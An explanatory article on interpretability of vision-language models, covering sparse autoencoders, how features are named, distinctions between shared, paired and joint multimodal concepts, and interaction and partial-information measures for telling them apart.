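# Multimodal concepts in vision-language models: features that depend on image and text, and how they are mislabelled

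## Vision-language models and the features inside them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes two modalities, or types of input: images and text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines a VLM as a function that takes visual and textual inputs and returns an output such as a sentence, a label or a score. Some VLMs write answers to questions about a photograph, while others score how well each of several captions fits it. To understand how a model gets from input to output, researchers try to describe its interior as a collection of features, each standing for a concept that a person would recognise, such as a kayak or a request for safety advice. Some of these features depend on the image, some on the text, and some on the combination, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

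### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A VLM first turns its inputs into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("kayaker" may become "kay" and "aker"), and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. It typically divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each patch from its pixels.

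After that, the model processes images and text in much the same way. Nearly all current VLMs use a transformer, a type of network that passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the revision as a sum. The vector at a given position after a layer equals the vector before it, plus what the attention step brings in from other positions, plus the output of a feed-forward step that works on that position alone. The vector at a given position and layer is called the activation there. "Embedding" also refers to the single vector that some networks produce at the end to summarize a whole image or sentence.

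### Two designs: the dual encoder and the generative VLM

A dual encoder has one network for images and a separate one for text. Each network turns its input into a single embedding. The two embeddings have the same number of dimensions, and the model outputs a score for how well they match. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP scales both embeddings to length one and takes their dot product, which then equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine for the true pairs and lowered it for the roughly one billion mismatched ones. The finished model can classify pictures without labelled examples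 of the classes. A user embeds the class names as text, embeds the picture, and picks the class name with the highest score. The two networks exchange no information before that final comparison.

Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, so a photograph of a kayak lies some distance from the word "kayak". Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings, on a sphere of radius one. They found a gap even in networks with random weights, because each network confines its outputs to a different narrow cone, and training preserves the distance. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined CLIP and SigLIP, a later dual encoder, and found that a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent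 of the squared distance between the two centres. They could tell images from texts without error using only an embedding's position along that direction. CLIP can still match images to captions, because the right caption only has to score higher than the others. Researchers still do not fully understand how the gap arises, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

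A generative VLM writes text. Liu, Li and colleagues built an influential one, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They connected CLIP's image network to an existing language model, Vicuna, with a single matrix that converts each patch vector into a visual token, a vector of the same length as a word embedding. In the LLaVA version that Neo and colleagues studied, a picture is split into 576 patches, which become 576 visual tokens. These go into the language model in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, as it would after a text-only prompt.

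Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the connecting matrix, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They never changed the weights of CLIP's image network. The language model had learned its concepts from text before it received any images. The visual tokens have no readable meaning when decoded through the model's vocabulary at the input, though Neo and colleagues found that the activations at those positions correspond more closely to words in later layers. They also found that each visual token carries largely local information. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average token, LLaVA 1.5 stopped mentioning the object in 72 per cent of the descriptions that had named it before.

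Later models use the same basic design but differ in the details. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, each representing sixteen patches. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges patches in blocks of four. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes visual tokens from three depths of the image network and adds them to the activations in the first three layers of the language model. In most generative VLMs, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which limits where the model can combine information from the image and the question.

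### Why neurons make poor features, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A feature is something inside the model whose strength a researcher can measure for each input. Neurons, the individual numbers in an activation vector, make poor features because a single one may be high for several unrelated things, such as boats in photographs and dates in contracts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) states that the internal representations of large VLMs remain highly entangled, and analyses that examine only individual neurons therefore mix unrelated concepts.

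The usual explanation is superposition. There are far more concepts worth representing than neurons in a layer. A layer can still represent them if each concept has its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mixture of many neurons, and if few concepts are present at once, so that overlaps between directions cause little interference. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, and you can't tell from its value alone which of them raised it.

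A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, use, with x for the activation and z for the list of feature strengths, the two steps are:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

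x̂ = W_dec z + b

The SAE first subtracts b, an offset it learns in training, then multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W_enc to get one number per feature. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the K largest of the rest and sets all others to zero. The result, z, is a long list of almost all zeros. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction for each feature. To compute the reconstruction x̂, the SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's strength in z, adds the products together, and adds b back.

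Training adjusts the matrices and b to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖, which is the length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) square that length in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which changes the training arithmetic but keeps the same aim.

In a toy example, the activation is x = (2.6, 2.3, 4), the offset is b = (1, 1, 1), the dictionary has four features and K = 2. Subtracting the offset gives x − b = (1.6, 1.3, 3). Each feature uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, which keeps the arithmetic short.

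| Feature | Direction | After W_enc | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| D | (0, −1, 0) | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |

Features A and B stay active. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) = (2.2, 2.6, 4). It misses x by (0.4, −0.3, 0), so the loss is 0.5. The first neuron alone would have been a bad guide here, because A and C both raise its activation and only the whole vector favours A.

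Real dictionaries are much larger. Lanza and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 features and K = 256, so at most about 0.2 per cent of the features can be active at any one position. They applied it to one layer of a LLaVA model, at both image and text positions, so a researcher can look up the same feature in both.

The dictionary entries may not be the model's own concepts. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction but contains no term for meaning, and the hope is that sparse sums will match things people recognise. Gao and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, an enormous dictionary with K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each small region of the space its own entry, yet reveal no structure. Reconstruction is also incomplete in practice. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well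 as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find the same features each time they are trained. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, they trained five SAEs of 4,096 features on the same embeddings from SigLIP2, a dual encoder, changing only the random seed. The average similarity between matched features was 0.16 over the whole dictionary, but 0.92 among the 512 most used features, which carried about 99 per cent of the total activation. The heavily used features therefore look like properties of the model, while a rarely used one may be an accident of the SAE's training run.

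### How a feature gets a name

Feature A does not come with a label. To find one, a researcher runs many inputs through the model and the SAE, records how strongly the feature fires on each (how far above zero it is), and collects the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Lanza and colleagues average a feature's strength over the patches of an image or the tokens of a text, and keep the five highest samples for each modality.

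With more than 100,000 features, nobody can inspect all these samples by hand, so a separate model, called the explainer, proposes a short phrase for what each feature's samples have in common. To show the explainer which part of each sample activated the feature, Lanza and colleagues black out the image patches where the feature stayed at zero and put brackets around the text tokens where it fired. If the samples share nothing clear, the explainer can answer that there is no concept.

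Researchers then test the phrase on examples. In detection scoring, a language model receives the phrase and a set of sentences, and picks out the sentences that contain the concept. The phrase scores well if these match the sentences on which the feature fired. In fuzzing scoring, the language model receives sentences with certain tokens marked, some correctly and some not, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the phrase.

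A name produced by this procedure is a hypothesis about the feature, and it can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work on automated naming in which a feature fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" earned a high score because it covered every case in which the feature fired, and the scoring method gave little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where it did not fire. The name had high recall but low precision. They add that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

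A deeper limitation is that top examples show only what tends to be present when a feature fires. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) therefore intervene on the model. They give a VLM an empty image, force one feature in its image network to be active, and ask the language model what it "sees". They present this as a complement to top examples, and they got their best results by combining the two. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also object that explanations from outside observation tend to be superficial, and they train a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. Top examples remain the most common method, but in a VLM, a researcher who looks only at the images or only at the texts may miss part of what made the feature fire.

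Lanza and colleagues print the top texts for one feature of this kind, all about photographs of people on the water. The feature fires on the pieces of "kayaker" and "paddling" and, in an answer about precautions, on the word "ensure". Such a feature might also fire when a user uploads a photograph of a kayaker in rough water and asks whether the person is in danger. It might fire for any picture of a kayak, whatever the user asks, or for any question about danger, whatever the picture shows. Or it might fire only when a picture of a kayak and a question about danger occur together. An explainer could reasonably propose "kayaking safety" in every one of these cases, so the label would not show whether the feature depends on the picture, the question or both.

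## Three meanings of a multimodal concept

Most papers would call a feature multimodal if either a picture of a kayak or the word "kayak" were enough to activate it. Some would use the same term for a feature that needed image and text together, such as one that fired only when a picture of a kayaker came with a question about danger. Researchers also apply the term to a concept with two separate features, one for kayaks in pictures and one for kayaks in text.

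### Definitions, with clear and doubtful cases

Visual and textual features are the simplest kinds. A visual feature's activation depends only on the image, and a textual feature's only on the text. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found clear cases of both in dual encoders: some features fired on badly cropped images, and others on patterns of names in text. One feature that Lanza and colleagues class as textual is more doubtful. It fires on the words "black and white" in answers about old photographs, but those answers describe how a picture looks. If the feature also fired on black-and-white photographs when the text didn't mention their colour, it would not be textual.

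A **shared concept** has one feature that responds to the same meaning in an image or in text, and either input alone is enough to activate it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on SAEs, gives the example of a single "zebra" feature that can be activated by a photograph of a zebra or by the text "a zebra in the savannah". There is some evidence of such features in generative VLMs too. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gave LLaVA 1.5 the same ImageNet classes (categories from a large collection of labelled photographs) as images and as text, and compared the 1 per cent of SAE features that were most active for each. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. The paper presents this result as preliminary and qualitative, and the overlap does not show what the overlapping features mean. In *Line of Sight* (2025), raters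 inspected the images and texts that activated a feature in LLaVA-NeXT, and called the feature multimodal if their descriptions of the two matched. They gave that label more often to features from later layers.

A feature can also fire in both modalities without having one meaning. For example, it could fire on photographs of beaches and on the phrase "terms and conditions". *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* uses two separate measures for this reason. The "multi-modal rate" covers features that have both a summary of their images and a summary of their texts, so the feature in this example would raise it despite not being a shared concept. The "consistency rate" is the percentage of features in the multi-modal rate whose two summaries get a consistency score above zero.

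**Paired features** are two features that stand for the same concept, one for images and one for text. For zebras, one feature would fire only on photographs and the other only on the word. Papadimitriou and colleagues found pairs like this in dual encoders. The two features fire on related inputs and point in similar directions, a connection the researchers call a bridge. However, bridges often join groups of features. An image feature for zebras might be connected to text features for zebras, stripes and safaris, which makes it hard to decide which of them, if any, has the same meaning.

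Whether a concept looks paired or shared can also depend on the SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that standard SAEs tend to use different features for images and text. It proposes an alternative that uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and then picks the next feature to fit what remains. In the paper's zebra example, the image and the text first activate separate features and then activate the same one.

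A **joint concept** is one whose presence can be determined only from the image and text together. For example, the caption "Lovely weather for a picnic" is sincere with a photograph of a sunny park but sarcastic with a photograph of a flooded one. The second photograph is not sarcastic on its own, so a feature for this kind of sarcasm would have to depend on both inputs.

The doubtful cases are features that respond somewhat to each input and more strongly to both. A feature might fire moderately for a picture of a kayak, moderately for a question about danger, and strongly when both are present. It depends on both inputs, but it may only be adding two separate effects, and we need a numerical test to find out.

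A similar doubt applies to the "multimodal neurons" in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026). The researchers prompted a model to recall the same knowledge about an entity from text alone, from visual cues, and from both. For each condition, they ranked the language model's neurons by contribution and kept the top 50, 100 or 1,000. The multimodal set comes from the runs with both cues. A neuron can enter that set because it responds strongly to the picture alone, so membership does not show that it needs both cues. Comparing this set with the other two is more informative, and the researchers measured how much the three overlap.

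### Written names inside pictures

The best-known use of "multimodal" for parts of a neural network comes from a comparison with the brain. In 2005, neuroscientists described human neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and images of the written name of a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP's image network. A Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs of the hero in costume, comic drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". Another neuron fires for the colour yellow and for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". For contrast, the paper shows a neuron from an older image classifier, Inception v1, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

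The neurons also fire, though more weakly, for associated things. For example, a neuron that responds to Donald Trump also responds to Mike Pence. The researchers therefore think of each neuron as something like a visual version of a topic, which is looser than a single concept.

The photographs, drawings and written names all reached CLIP's image network as pixels, its only type of input. If a modality is a type of input, the Spider-Man neuron responds to one modality in several styles. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that by "text" they mean text that the model reads inside an image. They suggest that the match with CLIP's text network is an additional form of multimodality, perhaps comparable to a human neuron that responds to hearing a word. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) cites studies in which human neurons that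 respond to a particular person also fired when someone said that person's name aloud. Those neurons respond to input from a second sense, which CLIP's image network does not have.

Whether a concept is multimodal depends on what counts as a modality. In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) criticise the two usual definitions. If modalities are human senses, a photograph and a printed sentence belong to the same one, since people see both, yet the field treats vision and language as different modalities. If modalities are ways of encoding data, PNG and JPEG files of the same picture are two modalities, which seems wrong for a task such as image recognition.

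One proposed definition of modality depends on the task. Two inputs are different modalities if they reach the learning system in different representations, or if they share a representation but consist of different kinds of information unit with no one-to-one mapping between them. Examples of such units include edges and texture for images and abstract concepts for text. A photograph of a spider and an image of the word "spider" have the same representation, so whether they are different modalities depends on the second condition. One could argue that a task that requires reading makes the written word a separate modality, while a task such as judging brightness does not.

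The type of input is the more useful criterion for sorting a VLM's features, because a researcher can change the pixels and the typed text separately. By this criterion, the Spider-Man neuron is a visual feature with an unusually abstract meaning.

It is also unclear how much a response to a written word depends on the word's meaning. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) tested whether CLIP, using only its image network, would match an image of the word "playground" with a photograph of a playground. It did so far more often than chance, though less accurately than CLIP matches photographs with typed text. But CLIP could also match images of nonsense strings with the same strings as typed text, although it had most likely never been shown those strings in natural images. It must therefore represent spelling as well as meaning, and a neuron that fires on a written name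 could be responding to either.

Later papers have sometimes described the CLIP neurons in broader terms. *Better Together* (2025) describes them as responding to the same concept "across both modalities", and its own experiment has a visual and a textual pathway. The researchers took 690 video clips from television shows, each paired with a line spoken by a character in it. They recorded every neuron's activation on the clip and on the line, then correlated the two across all the clips. A high correlation would be evidence of a shared concept. The earlier experiment with pictures of written names did not provide that kind of evidence, because it gave CLIP no typed text.

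### Pictures that become words

In generative VLMs, "multimodal" has often meant that the model takes in an image and outputs a related word. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied an extreme case, a model that joins GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image network trained without language. Only one matrix connects the two, and other researchers had trained it on captioned images while leaving GPT-J's weights unchanged. The paper compares this setup to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. A positive answer would suggest "amodal" representations, common to several senses, which is close to the idea of a shared concept.

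They looked for neurons that helped turn the image into the caption. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation on the image by the effect that a small increase in that activation would have on the score of a noun in the caption. They then decoded the neuron's output weights through GPT-J's vocabulary to see which words it made more likely. One neuron in layer 14 fires on horses in pictures and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". But the visual tokens at the input decoded into words that fitted the picture no better than words decoded from random vectors. The translation from image to language therefore seems to happen inside GPT-J. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of its 28.

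The words fit the pictures only moderately well. On CLIPScore, a measure of how well text fits an image, the neurons' words averaged 23.4, compared with 21.7 for words from randomly matched neurons and 23.6 for the model's own captions. These figures exclude about half of the high-scoring neurons, whose output was not mostly readable words. Switching off the top-scoring neurons changed the captions, so these neurons affect what the model writes. But the inputs in these experiments were pictures, so the results do not establish whether the horse neuron would fire if a user typed "horse". Without that evidence, it could be a visual feature that happens to promote a word.

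Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, call a concept multimodal if it has a meaning in both images and words. They choose a word, such as "dog", and gather pictures for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain it. For each picture, they take the model's activation just before it writes the word. They then break these activations down into 20 directions, using a method similar in purpose to an SAE, and treat each direction as a concept. A concept's visual meaning is given by the five pictures whose activations are strongest in that direction, and its textual meaning by the words the direction makes most likely when decoded through the vocabulary.

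For "dog", one concept covers hot dogs, and others cover black dogs, brown dogs, long-haired dogs and puppies. When the researchers tested the concepts on new pictures of dogs, the words of the most active concept scored 0.61 for fit with the picture, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. In the early layers of the language model, the words fitted no better than random ones. The fit improved at around layers 20 to 25 of 32.

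The main results come from the last layer before the model chooses its next word. One would expect dog-related words there, so the finer distinctions, such as hot dogs and puppies, are more interesting. As in the GPT-J study, the textual side consists of words the model might write, and the experiment never replaces the picture with typed text. The model was also always writing captions, so the experiment can't show whether a concept would disappear if a user asked about something else in the picture. A concept that is "multimodal" in this sense could be a visual feature, a shared concept or even a joint one.

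### Concepts "represented jointly"

Lanza and colleagues define multimodal concepts as "concepts represented jointly in the visual and textual inputs". On one reading, these are shared concepts, which appear in both the image and the text and have one feature that responds to both. Their example of a breakfast-food feature fits this reading, since it fires on pictures of breakfast plates and on words such as "eggs" and "bacon".

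On the other reading, a multimodal concept is a joint concept, with one part supplied by the image and another by the text. Their introduction gives an example that suggests this reading, a feature that depends on an object or region in the image and on a property, relation or action in the text.

This difference can lead to mislabelled features. The procedure counts a feature as multimodal when separate descriptions of its images and its texts agree, which suits shared concepts. If a feature responded to kayaks in the image and to danger in the text, the two descriptions would probably disagree. The procedure could then classify the feature as visual or textual, even though it fits the example in the introduction well.

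### What makes a feature fire, and what information it carries

Dhimoïla and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to merge when they use the word "multimodal". One is which inputs make a feature fire. They measure this with energy, the average of the squared activation, calculated separately for images and texts. A feature that fires with a strength of 2 on one image in a hundred and never on text has an energy of 0.04 for images and 0 for text. They call a feature unimodal if almost all its energy is in one modality, and bimodal if both modalities have a substantial share.

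The other question is what information the feature carries. Modality-specific information, such as an image being badly cropped, concerns only one modality. Cross-modal information is shared by images and texts, and it helps align the embeddings of a picture and its caption.

Whether a feature is unimodal or bimodal does not determine whether the information it carries is modality-specific or cross-modal. For example, a feature that fires only on photographs of zebras is unimodal, but the captions of those photographs are also about zebras. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that some unimodal features in ordinary SAEs carry cross-modal information. Paired features are of this type, and a researcher who looked only at when they fire would mistake them for a visual feature and an unrelated textual one.

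The reverse is possible in principle. Suppose a feature fires on badly cropped photographs and, equally often and strongly, on patterns of names in text. It is bimodal because energy is averaged over each collection, regardless of whether the images and texts match. But the feature firing on a photograph doesn't help you predict the caption. The bimodal features that the researchers inspected, in an SAE trained to favour such features, instead consistently captured the same colours, objects or actions in both modalities.

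These terms do not cover joint concepts. The researchers studied only dual encoders, where each embedding comes from either an image or a text. A feature in a generative VLM can receive input from both at once, and its average activations on images and on texts would not show whether it depends on the combination.

### Three hard cases

A photograph of a stop sign contains a red octagon and the word STOP. Both enter the model as pixels, so a feature that fires on the sign is visual if typed text doesn't affect it. Even if the feature fires only on the octagon and the letters together, and not on a blank octagon or on STOP painted on a wall, it doesn't represent a joint concept, because both parts come from the image. If the feature also fired on the typed words "stop sign" without a picture, the concept would be shared.

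Naming the feature after the sign without first changing the lettering would be a mistake, because text can outweigh everything else in a picture when a model classifies it. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

A clearer example of a joint concept is the contradiction between a photograph of a red car and the caption "a blue car". If red and blue are shared concepts, the photograph activates the red feature and the caption activates the blue one. If each color has paired image and text features, the image feature for red fires together with the text feature for blue. In both cases, representing the contradiction itself would take another feature, which fires for this pair but not for the same photograph captioned "a red car" or for a photograph of a blue car with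 the same caption. CLIP can give the contradictory pair a lower score, but it calculates the score after its two networks have finished, so neither network contains a feature for the contradiction.

The last case is a photograph of a red car with the question "what colour is it?" A feature for the car's redness is visual if it fires just as strongly when the user asks how many doors the car has. A feature for questions about colour is textual. The answer "red" depends on both inputs, because it would change if the car were blue or the question were about its doors. A feature that stands for "the answer is red", and fires just before the model writes the word, would therefore represent a joint concept. Once the model has written "red", the word is a text token, and a shared feature for red may fire on it.

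The kinds differ in what happens when a researcher changes one input and keeps the other fixed.

| Kind | Example | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual feature | The car in the picture is red | The activation changes with the image and stays the same when the text changes |
| Textual feature | The user is asking about colour | The activation changes with the text and stays the same when the image changes |
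| Shared concept | Zebra, in a photograph or a sentence | One feature fires on the concept in an image with unrelated text, and on the same concept in text with an unrelated image or none |
| Paired features | Zebra in photographs; zebra in sentences | Two features fire on the same meaning, one only when it is in an image and the other only when it is in text |
| Joint concept | The caption contradicts the photograph | Neither input is enough to predict whether the feature fires, and changing either one can switch it on or off |

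## When a feature depends on image and text together

To tell whether a feature combines image and text or only adds their separate effects, a researcher needs to measure its activation with the relevant content in neither input, only in the image, only in the text, and in both.

### The two-by-two table

The four activations are f00, f10, f01 and f11, where the first digit is 1 if the image contains the relevant content and the second is 1 if the text does.

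| | Danger absent from text | Danger present in text |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak absent from image | f00 | f01 |
| Kayak present in image | f10 | f11 |

Adding a kayak to the picture, with nothing about danger in the text, changes the activation by f10 − f00. Adding danger to the text, with no kayak in the picture, changes it by f01 − f00. If the feature only summed these two effects, f11 would equal f00 plus both changes, which is f10 + f01 − f00. The interaction is the difference between the real f11 and that sum:

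interaction = f11 − f10 − f01 + f00

Some simple patterns, with made-up activations, show how the formula behaves.

| Pattern | f00 | f10 | f01 | f11 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Textual | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Image response amplified by text | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
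| Match detector | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Mismatch detector | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −12 |

The match and mismatch detectors depend on the same property in the image and the text. For a photograph of a car and its caption, "present" could mean red and "absent" could mean blue. The mismatch detector then fires for a red car captioned "a blue car" and for a blue car captioned "a red car".

The additive feature responds to both the image and the text, but its interaction is zero, like that of the visual and textual features. A feature with zero interaction can therefore still depend on both inputs.

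The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the kind of feature either. It is negative for both the shared concept, where a second zebra adds nothing once the first has activated the feature, and the mismatch detector, where a second red switches the feature off. The size of the interaction depends partly on how strongly the feature fires in general. A shared feature that fired at 12 instead of 6 would have an interaction of −12, the same as the mismatch detector in the table.

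The shared feature and the mismatch detector differ only in the last cell, f11, where red is in both the image and the text. A researcher who tested red in the image alone and red in the text alone would get the same results for both features. Ordinary data often contain no examples for some of the cells, since most captions match their pictures.

Even all four activations don't determine what a feature means. The pattern (0, 6, 6, 6) fits a feature for zebras, but it also fits one with unrelated meanings, such as beaches and "terms and conditions". Similarly, an additive feature could be a shared concept that responds more strongly to a zebra in both inputs than in one, or a mixture of two concepts, such as kayaks in the image and danger in the text.

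*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a benchmark with eight image conditions, and four of them could also fill the "absent" row: no image, a blank image, random noise and a harmless photograph. A feature may react differently to each, so the interaction can depend on which one a researcher chooses.

### How a threshold turns a sum into joint dependence

A feature can require both the image and the text even if the model only adds their effects. Suppose the feature's activation is ReLU(3i + 3t − 4), where i is 1 if the kayak is in the image and 0 if not, and t is 1 if danger is in the text and 0 if not. The activation is 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

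| Image (i) | Text (t) | 3i + 3t − 4 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Before ReLU, the interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. After ReLU, the pattern is (0, 0, 0, 2) and the interaction is 2. With an offset of −2 instead of −4, the pattern would be (0, 1, 1, 4), and with no offset it would be (0, 3, 3, 6). Depending on the offset, the same sum of image and text effects can therefore produce a feature that requires both inputs, one that responds to either and more strongly to both, or one that is additive.

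An interaction in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature may come from the SAE itself, because the SAE applies ReLU, and often TopK, to the activations it reads from the model. In the toy example in the first section, with K = 2, TopK set feature C to zero because A and B were stronger. Suppose a different question lowered the second neuron from 2.3 to 1.05 and changed nothing else. A would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, and C would enter the top two with a strength of 1.6. C's activation would have changed with the text, even though its direction doesn't involve the neuron that changed. Computing the interaction on the encoder's output before ReLU and TopK would show whether it was already present in the model's activations.

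How a feature is classified also depends on the scale used to measure its activation. Some analyses record only whether a feature fires, which turns the additive pattern (0, 3, 3, 6) into (0, 1, 1, 1), which looks like a shared concept, and the amplified response (0, 4, 0, 8) into (0, 1, 0, 1), which looks visual. Taking logarithms can also remove an interaction. Activations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have an interaction of 3, but their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which have an interaction of 0.

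### Partial information decomposition

Another way to describe dependence on two inputs is to measure how much each one helps to predict the output. Information theory calls this measure mutual information, and I(X; Y) is the information that X provides about Y. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If a feature fires half the time and the image fully determines whether it fires, the image provides one bit about the feature.

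Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources provide about an outcome into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, and unique information (U₁ or U₂) from only one of them. Synergistic information (S) is available only from the two together. With the image as X₁, the text as X₂ and the feature's activation as Y, the parts satisfy

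I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

The method is called partial information decomposition (PID). The quantities on the left come from ordinary information theory, but three equations can't determine four unknowns, so PID also needs a definition of redundancy. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of that outcome on average. They keep the smaller amount, then average over the outcomes.

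Suppose the relevant content is present in the image half the time and, independently, in the text half the time. The mismatch detector computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which means it fires if exactly one input has the content. It fires half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it will fire. Knowing only the image or only the text leaves the chance of firing at one half, so neither provides any information by itself. Knowing both determines whether it fires, so all of the information is synergistic (S = 1 bit).

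The feature that requires both inputs computes AND. It fires a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about whether it fires is 0.811 bits. If the picture has no kayak, the feature cannot fire, and no uncertainty remains. If the picture has a kayak, the feature fires half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. These two cases are equally common, so the average uncertainty after seeing the picture is 0.5 bits, and the picture provides the other 0.311 bits. The text provides the same amount. Since the two sources are also equally informative about each outcome, all 0.311 bits count as redundant under Williams and Beer's definition, and neither source provides unique information. The remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic.

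A shared feature computes OR, since either input is enough to make it fire. OR has the same PID values as AND, because relabelling "present" as "absent" and "fires" as "silent" turns one into the other, and information measures don't depend on labels. PID therefore can't distinguish a shared concept from a feature that requires both inputs, although the difference is obvious from the four activations. The half bit of synergy in a shared feature is real in the information-theoretic sense, because if the picture has no zebra, you also need the text to know whether the feature fires.

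The other patterns, again with independent and evenly split inputs, give the following values in bits.

| Pattern | Redundant | Unique to image | Unique to text | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Textual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared (OR) | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both required (AND) | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Match or mismatch detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

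The additive feature has zero interaction but one bit of synergy. You need both inputs to work out whether its activation is 0, 3 or 6, even though the activation is only a sum. Synergy and interaction are therefore different quantities, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

The amplified response is missing from the table because its values depend on how redundancy is defined. Researchers have disputed the definition since Williams and Beer's paper. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that their measure doesn't fully capture the concept and proposes a geometric alternative. In 2014, Bertschinger and colleagues published another definition, which much of the work on multimodal models now uses. Roughly, it defines synergy as the information the two sources together give about the outcome, minus the least they could give if their relationship to each other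 changed but each kept its own relationship to the outcome.

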